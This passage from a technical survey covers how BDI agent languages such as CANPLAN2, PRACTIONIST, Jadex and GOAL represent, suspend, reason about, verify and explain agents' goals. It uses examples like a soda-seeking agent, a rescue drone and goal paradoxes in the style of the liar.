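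An agent may need to clean up even when its goal succeeds. Suppose the thirsty agent has phoned the shop to reserve a can of soda when a friend gives it one. With CAN's Goal(s, P, f), the goal succeeds at once and the rest of the plan is discarded, so the agent never cancels the reservation. Harland and colleagues recommend that an agent abort its current plan when something other than its own actions settles the goal. In the 2014 life cycle, however, a goal that succeeds is simply dropped.

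Most agent platforms left such matters to the programmer. Of the six that Harland and colleagues compared, only SPARK let programmers attach a clean-up plan to aborting, and none let them attach one to suspending or resuming. Their proposal translates these plans into ordinary plan rules, so other AgentSpeak-style languages could adopt it. They assume that clean-up plans always finish and never fail. They tested the proposal with a Prolog prototype on Alice's case and left proofs of its properties to future work.

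Neither paper covers how an agent should decide whether to suspend or abort a goal, though the progress estimates described earlier could help. Harland and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent might favour the goals closest to completion, or suspend an achievement goal if pursuing it would violate a maintenance goal.

### When the impossible becomes possible again

An agent may drop its soda goal because it believes the manufacturer has gone out of business, and then hear that a new owner has restarted production. None of the commitment strategies restores the goal, because they only determine how long an agent keeps a goal it already has. The agent must either adopt the goal again or have kept it in some form, as Khan and Lespérance's agents do with their inactive goals.

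In CANPLAN2, a motivation rule can create the goal again, as it does for Sardina and Padgham's cleaning robot when its other work is gone and the room is still dirty. But the rule doesn't test the goal's failure condition, that the robot has work. A robot that is idle and believes it has work waiting will create the goal, find that the goal has failed, remove it and create it again, as long as both beliefs last. The programmer can prevent this by making the rule apply only when the robot has no work. Motivation rules also create only top-level goals, so they can't recreate a soda goal that was part of a plan for quenching thirst.

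An agent can suspend a doubtful goal instead of dropping it. In the 2014 life cycle, a suspended goal can have a reconsideration condition, such as "soda is on sale again". When the condition becomes true, the agent reconsiders the goal and may leave it suspended, return it to pending, reactivate it or abort it. For instance, Alice's assistant should not resume work on her paper if the travel money has run out in the meantime.

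Whether an agent should drop or suspend a goal it believes is impossible depends on how it came to believe this. If someone has drunk the last bottle of a rare wine, keeping the goal of tasting it uses memory for no benefit. But if the agent drops a goal because of a rumour that a product is discontinued, it won't pursue that goal again even if the rumour is false, unless some rule can recreate it. A suspended goal also needs to stay linked to the goal it served. An agent that wanted soda to quench its thirst, and has since drunk water, has no reason to go back to the shop when soda is back in stock.

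## Can an agent express and reason about the status of its own goals?

The language of a CANPLAN2 agent has no sentence that means "I am stuck", even though its interpreter responds to that fact. If a friend phoned the thirsty agent at the empty shelf to ask how the shopping was going, the agent could report its belief that the soda has run out, but it could not add, as a person would, that it is stuck.

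### Facts about soda and facts about the program

Logicians distinguish an object language, which people use to talk about some subject, from a metalanguage, which they use to talk about the object language. The sentences in a CANPLAN2 agent's belief base and the conditions in its plans belong to the object level. They concern things like soda, shops and money. Statements about the agent's own beliefs, goals and plans belong to the meta-level. The agent's plans can test only object-level conditions, so they have uneven access to the status of a goal:

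| Status | What it amounts to in CANPLAN2 | Can a plan test it? |
|---|---|---|
| achieved | the success condition follows from the belief base | yes, with ?HasSoda |
| impossible | no path that is still open leads to soda | no, but it can test a sign of it, with ?Discontinued |
| blocked | no transition rule gives the strategy a next step | no |

Even from the first test, the agent learns only whether it has soda, because its belief base doesn't record that HasSoda is the success condition of one of its goals. In the second row, the programmer decided in advance that the goal is unachievable if the product is discontinued. If soda becomes unobtainable for another reason, such as a new law, the agent can believe that the law exists without concluding anything about its goal.

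No sentence about the world, however, corresponds to a goal being blocked. The symbol for it, ↛, occurs only in the premises of Sardina and Padgham's transition rules, so a programmer can't write a plan that makes the agent ask a shopkeeper for help under the context condition "my attempt to get soda is blocked". Jason's goal-deletion events partly address this by letting a program react at the moment a plan fails.

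### Goals as records

A program can ask about the status of a goal more easily if it stores the goal as an object with properties. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, describe a framework called PRACTIONIST that does this. A goal g is a pair

g = ⟨σ, π⟩

where σ is the success condition and π is the possibility condition, which states whether the agent can achieve g. The programmer implements both for each kind of goal, and the agent evaluates them using its beliefs. Desires and intentions are attitudes towards these pairs, so an agent can desire a goal that it believes is impossible, but it won't turn that desire into an intention.

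The agent also has a model of how its goals are related:

- g₁ is inconsistent with g₂ if g₂ fails whenever g₁ succeeds. The programmer can specify which of the two the agent prefers.
- g₁ entails g₂ if g₂ succeeds whenever g₁ does.
- g₁ is a precondition of g₂ if g₁ must succeed before the agent can pursue g₂.
- g₁ depends on g₂ if g₂ is a precondition of g₁ and must also remain successful while the agent pursues g₁.

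Suppose such an agent wants soda. It first checks whether it believes getting soda is possible and whether this goal is inconsistent with any goals it is already pursuing. If so, it commits to soda only if it prefers soda to those inconsistent goals, which it then drops. Next it checks whether it already has soda, or is pursuing some other goal that entails having it, such as buying everything on a shopping list that includes soda. In either case it needs no separate plan. Otherwise it pursues any preconditions, such as having money, and then selects a plan for getting soda.

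If every plan for a goal fails, a PRACTIONIST agent considers other goals that entail it. If the agent has no plan for those either, its intention has failed. Morreale and colleagues point out that the agent may still believe the original goal was possible, so PRACTIONIST distinguishes an impossible goal from one for which the agent has run out of plans.

A programmer still writes the possibility condition in advance, like the failure condition in CAN. However, a PRACTIONIST agent commits to a goal only if it believes the possibility condition, whereas a CAN agent pursues a goal unless it believes the failure condition. Suppose neither agent has a belief about whether a shop nearby sells soda. A PRACTIONIST agent whose possibility condition π is "a shop nearby sells soda" stays at home, while a CAN agent whose failure condition is "no shop nearby sells soda" sets out.

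The relations between goals can also be too strict. PRACTIONIST automatically treats achieving φ and achieving ¬φ as inconsistent. An agent that wants to open a window to air a room and close it by evening would have to choose between the two goals, although it could achieve one after the other.

Jadex also stores goals explicitly. Braubach and Pokahr argue in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* that a rational agent should be aware of all its goals, including those it hasn't yet decided to pursue, because otherwise it can't reason about them. In the older Procedural Reasoning System, a goal was an event inside the stack of plans that had produced it. The system recorded which plans it had tried for the goal, and removed the goal when none were left to try.

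Braubach and Pokahr allow a goal to remain active when the agent has no plan for it. They call it a long-term goal if the agent expects to find a way to pursue it later, and an interest goal if the agent expects to contribute nothing, as when a football fan wants a team to win. The programmer has to specify when the agent stops looking for plans, when it looks again and when the goal succeeds or fails. In the meantime, the goal still counts when the agent chooses among its goals, so the agent won't take up a conflicting goal unless that goal is more important. For example, a fan who wants one team to win won't bet on the other team and then try to help it win.

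Jadex also has meta-level goals, which concern the agent's own plans. When several plans apply to a goal, the interpreter can create a meta-level goal to choose among them. A plan for this meta-level goal receives the candidates as data, compares them and returns one. It might select the plan that uses the fewest resources, or avoid one that failed yesterday. In principle the agent might then need a third goal, to choose among plans for choosing plans. The programmer can prevent this by supplying only one plan for the meta-level goal.

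### McCarthy's robot

John McCarthy wanted robots to know much more about their own minds. In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997), he argues that a robot should observe its goal structure and form sentences about it. A stack of subgoals allows this only if it is "observable and not merely obeyable". An AgentSpeak intention is obeyable, because the interpreter executes whatever plan is on top. It would be observable if the agent could also form the sentence "I am looking for soda because I am thirsty" and use it in its reasoning.

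McCarthy's list of what a robot needs to know about itself also includes which goals it can currently achieve, how it arrived at its beliefs, and what it has done in the past. A simple journal of past successes and failures would help the agent at the broken vending machine. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) similarly wants a theorem-proving program to notice that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas.

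Another of McCarthy's examples shows how reasoning about achievability can simplify a task. Someone has to colour a map of the United States with four colours so that neighbouring states always differ. California has only three neighbours, so there will be a colour left for it however the other states are coloured. The goal of colouring California therefore can't become unachievable, and one can leave it until last. With California set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours left, so one can postpone it too. Continuing like this gives an order for colouring all the states without having to change a colour.

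**Names for conditions.** To reason like this in general, an agent must be able to refer to goals and conditions as objects. In ordinary first-order logic, predicates apply to objects and not to claims. McCarthy therefore writes Holds(Hungry, s) instead of Hungry(s), where s is a situation. Hungry is then an object that the agent can compare with others, such as Thirsty. The same notation can describe what the agent will notice about itself. In slightly simplified form, two of McCarthy's formulas are

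```
Knows(machine,  ∀s (LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s))))
Knows(machine, ¬∀s (LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s))))
```

If the first formula is true of a machine, the machine knows that it will notice whenever its battery is low, so if it notices nothing, it can conclude that the battery is fine. If the second is true, perhaps because the machine has a broken sensor, it knows that it might not notice a low battery, so it has a reason to check.

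*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) also uses names for conditions, in a later version of the theory of prioritised goals. One agent can ask another to adopt the goal φ, and the formula φ is an argument of the action "request". Khan therefore assumes axioms that encode formulas as terms, the expressions that stand for objects in first-order logic. The request is possible only if the second agent doesn't already have φ as a goal at any level.

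An agent that is stuck may need to establish that it doesn't know something, such as the code of a safe. To do this, it must show that the code doesn't follow from its beliefs. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, explains why this is harder than showing that something does follow. Everything follows from an inconsistent theory, so proving that a sentence doesn't follow also proves that the theory is consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore lets the agent conclude that if its beliefs are consistent, the code doesn't follow from them.

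This problem arises for a robot that has to prove the result from its own beliefs. The interpreter of a simple agent language computes the answer instead. If the belief base contains finitely many propositional sentences, a program can always determine whether φ follows from them.

### A goal that is achieved only if it is not achieved

Once a language has names for goals and a predicate "achieved", a goal's condition can mention whether goals are achieved, and this can lead to contradictions. Suppose Ann makes three New Year's resolutions: to run a marathon, to learn Spanish, and to fail at least one of her resolutions. By December she has run the marathon and learnt Spanish. If she has achieved the third resolution, she has failed none, so she hasn't achieved it. If she hasn't achieved it, she has failed one, so she has achieved it.

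Let g be the third goal. The reasoning relies on the principle that a goal is achieved if and only if its condition is true:

Achieved(g) ↔ ¬Achieved(marathon) ∨ ¬Achieved(Spanish) ∨ ¬Achieved(g)

Since Ann has achieved the first two goals, this reduces to

Achieved(g) ↔ ¬Achieved(g),

which is a contradiction. It is a version of the liar paradox, the problem of whether "this sentence is false" is true. If Ann had given up on Spanish, there would have been no paradox, because she would have achieved the third resolution by failing the second. Saul Kripke observed in 1975 that ordinary statements about truth can also become paradoxical through an unlucky combination of facts.

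Forbidding goals that mention themselves doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann's only goal is that Bob achieve his goal, and Bob's only goal is that Ann not achieve hers. Then Ann achieves her goal if and only if Bob achieves his, which happens if and only if Ann doesn't achieve hers. This is the same contradiction, even though neither goal mentions itself.

**Tarski and Montague.** In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language with classical logic and the means to refer to its own sentences can't define a predicate True for which

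True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

holds for every sentence φ of the language. The corners turn a sentence into its name. Given the principle about Ann's goals, "achieved" is a truth predicate for goal conditions, so Tarski's result applies to it. Tarski's remedy was to put the truth predicate in a metalanguage, where it applies only to sentences of the object language.

In 1963, Richard Montague showed that a weaker notion, such as an agent knowing that it has achieved a goal, also leads to a contradiction if everything the agent knows is true and the agent knows everything that the theory can prove. The contradiction arises from a goal h, which is that the agent not know that it has achieved h.

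1. If the agent knows that it has achieved h, then it has achieved h, so the condition of h is true and the agent doesn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know that it has achieved h.
2. Not knowing this is the condition of h, so the agent has achieved h.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove that the agent has achieved h. By the second principle it knows this, which contradicts step 1.

GOAL avoids these paradoxes by using two separate languages. De Boer and colleagues define the first as a plain propositional language for facts about the world, and all of the agent's beliefs and goals are sentences in this language. The second language adds the operators B (belief) and G (goal), which apply only to sentences of the first. The formula G(soda) ∧ ¬B(soda) belongs to the second language, and the agent can test it before choosing an action. G(¬G(soda)) belongs to neither. So a GOAL agent can check its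 goals, but it can't have beliefs or goals about them. De Boer and colleagues prove that their axioms for the second language are sound and complete.

The separation also excludes many harmless goals:

- to find out whether the shop is open, which is a goal about one's beliefs;
- to stop wanting cigarettes;
- to achieve at least one of today's other goals before noon;
- to keep some other goal achievable.

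The loss is small for beliefs about beliefs. De Boer and colleagues note that if an agent always knows what it believes and what it doesn't, every formula with nested belief operators is equivalent to one without nesting. But this equivalence doesn't make up for the loss of goals about beliefs or about other goals.

The chosen-worlds logics are more permissive. They allow the formula GOAL(◇¬GOAL(smoke)), which describes someone who wants to stop wanting to smoke. Such nesting can't create a liar paradox, because an operator applies to a formula directly and not to its name, and no formula can be part of itself. But without names for formulas, these logics can express a goal such as "fail at least one of my goals" only by listing the goals.

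A language with names can avoid the paradox by sorting its goals into levels. Goals at level 0 concern only the world, and goals at level 1 may also mention whether the agent has achieved goals at level 0. Ann's third resolution then becomes a goal to fail at least one of her level-0 resolutions, and in December she has failed it. This removes the paradox but changes her original goal, which was about all her resolutions. A logic that encodes formulas as terms, like Khan's, needs some restriction of this kind.

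**A blocked goal that isn't.** The same problem arises for "blocked", and in a rule that a programmer might well want to write. Suppose a designer adds a test blocked(getSoda) to CANPLAN2, and the library contains these two rules:

- getSoda : SodaInShop ← goToShop ; takeSoda
- getSoda : blocked(getSoda) ← askShopkeeper

There is no soda, so the first plan isn't applicable. The second plan is applicable if and only if the goal is blocked, and the goal is blocked if and only if the agent has no applicable plan for it. The second plan is therefore applicable if and only if it isn't applicable.

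CANPLAN2's rules avoid this circle. When a rule for falling back or restarting has ↛ in its premise, the ↛ applies to a smaller part of the program in the conclusion. Whether the whole program can take a step then depends on whether its parts can, just as Tarski's metalanguage depends on the object language. A designer could add a test in the same way, by letting a plan test only whether other goals, or other plans for its own goal, are blocked. The test could also refer to the previous execution cycle, so that the agent would ask the shopkeeper one cycle after getting stuck, without contradiction.

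### Does an agent know what its goals are?

Reasoning about one's goals is only useful if one is right about what they are. Logics of belief and goals often guarantee this with one or both of two introspection axioms:

- positive: GOAL(φ) → BEL(GOAL(φ))
- negative: ¬GOAL(φ) → BEL(¬GOAL(φ))

Rao and Georgeff adopt the positive axiom. An agent that satisfies both axioms and has consistent beliefs cannot be wrong about its goals. Suppose it believes it has the goal φ when it doesn't. By the negative axiom, it also believes that it doesn't have this goal, so its beliefs are inconsistent. The positive axiom rules out the opposite mistake, believing it lacks a goal it has.

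Hobbs and Gordon accept neither axiom for people. They accept only their defeasible rule that someone who believes they have a goal does have it. A student would be an exception if she sincerely believed she wanted to become a doctor but only wanted to please her parents. This looser account suits a theory of people, but a designer can build an agent that looks up its goals in a goal base. Even an agent with perfect introspection knows only which goals it has, not whether it can achieve them.

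Hobbs and Gordon also apply their rule to groups, where it doesn't work as they intend. In their theory, the members of a group share a goal if the group has the goal and they mutually believe that it does. Hobbs and Gordon then use the rule to infer that each member has the goal too. But the members' mutual belief is about the group's goal, not their own. A worker at General Motors may believe that the company wants to sell cars without personally wanting to sell any. The inference needs a further premise, that members adopt the goals of their group.

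### Proving that an agent will reach its goal

People may also want to reason about an agent's goals, for example to check a program before relying on it. De Boer and colleagues gave GOAL a proof theory for this purpose. A GOAL program is a set of conditional actions with no fixed order, a design they took from UNITY, a language for concurrent programs. Each action has a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. Basic actions change the belief base, while the special actions `adopt` and `drop` change the goal base.

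A proof has two stages. The first establishes statements of the form {φ} a {ψ}, which mean that if φ holds and the agent does a, then ψ holds afterwards. The second combines these into statements about whole runs of the program, in particular that φ leads to ψ, meaning that whenever φ holds, ψ will hold then or later. A program for the thirsty agent could have two conditional actions:

- if B(home) ∧ G(soda), do goToShop;
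- if B(shop) ∧ G(soda), do takeSoda.

Assume that the agent always believes it is in exactly one place, that goToShop changes this belief from home to shop, and that takeSoda adds the belief that the agent has soda. The proof then goes as follows:

1. {B(home) ∧ G(soda)} goToShop {B(shop) ∧ G(soda)}. The goal survives the walk, because a GOAL agent loses a goal only if it comes to believe the condition or explicitly drops the goal.
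2. {B(shop) ∧ G(soda)} takeSoda {B(soda)}.
3. In each of these situations only one action is possible, and the proof theory assumes that the agent doesn't ignore any of its actions forever. So the agent eventually does it.
4. Therefore B(home) ∧ G(soda) leads to B(soda). By axiom A4, the agent then no longer has the goal.

De Boer and colleagues verify the program of a shopping agent whose goal is to buy two books online. They prove that the agent always reaches a state in which it believes it has bought both.

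The proof language can express things that the agent can't. The agent's conditions describe only its present mental state, so it can't represent that its goal leads to success. The proof language also has a formula for whether an action is enabled, meaning that the agent could do it now. A person using the proof theory can therefore express that an agent is stuck by stating that none of its actions are enabled.

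However, this proof, like those of Dastani and colleagues, is only about beliefs. An action in GOAL is an update to the belief base, so step 2 is correct even if the shelf is empty. To prove that the agent will actually have soda, one would need a model of the shop and a proof that the agent's beliefs about it stay accurate.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

After an agent program has run, people may want to know why the agent acted as it did, and the answer often involves a change in its goals. Khan treats this as a question about actual causes, the events in a particular history that brought about a particular effect. An event can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it. If two people are about to warn a driver that a road is closed and one speaks first, that warning causes the driver to turn round, even though the second warning would have had the same effect. Khan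 therefore builds on an account of causation that analyses the sequence of actions instead of asking whether the effect would have happened without the event. Khan extends this account so that changes in goals can be effects and actions that change goals can be causes.

In Khan's example, a rescue drone can reach its destination through waypoint A or waypoint B. Its most important goal is to reach the destination, and its second is to visit A before it gets there. The controller knows there is a thunderstorm at A, but the drone doesn't. In this model, drones never fly to a place where they know there is a storm, and storms never end.

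At first the drone can achieve both goals as far as it knows, so it intends both. If the controller tells it about the storm, no remaining path takes it to the destination through A. By the rules for prioritised goals, the second goal becomes inactive, and the drone flies through B. The controller's warning explains this choice by changing what the drone knew, and therefore what it intended. This is a better explanation than that B is on the way to the destination, since A is too. To find such explanations without being told the drone's goals, an observer must also infer them from its behaviour, and Khan combines the causal theory with a model of this inference.

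The framework makes two simplifying assumptions that limit the explanations. Agents' knowledge is always true, so a false alarm can't explain a detour. The drones also adopt every goal the controller requests, so there is no need to explain why one of them agreed.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends an earlier method for answering "why did you do X?" so that it can also answer "why did you do X instead of F?", which people often want to know. The method uses a tree of the agent's goals, the ways of achieving them and the actions involved. It explains an action by listing the desires, beliefs and valuings (preferences for one option over another) behind it. Earlier research had found that people explain their own choices in these terms.

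In the main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card, its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from a machine in Ann's office if Ann is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six factors:

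- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two factors remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. The other four would have been the same with a colleague's card, so they don't explain the choice. The method removes them by finding the point in the tree where the two options diverge and ignoring most of what is above it.

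People often don't state the alternative. The method then collects the factors relevant to any alternative that could have replaced the action. For the agent's own card, these alternatives include going to the shop, and all six factors are relevant again in that comparison. The person asking therefore gets the shorter answer only if they say what they expected.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the length of the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid alternative to it. The contrastive explanations were significantly shorter. However, the method as defined covers only an agent that selects one option and carries it out. An agent that tries to buy soda, gets stuck and falls back on water would also have to explain why it abandoned its first choice, which requires a record that it was blocked.

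Winikoff also tested the explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive explanations, and some that these led to more trust, a stronger sense of understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. These measures mostly concern how people felt about the system. An explanation that reveals a bad reason for an action should lower their trust, so a low score doesn't always mean the explanation was poor.
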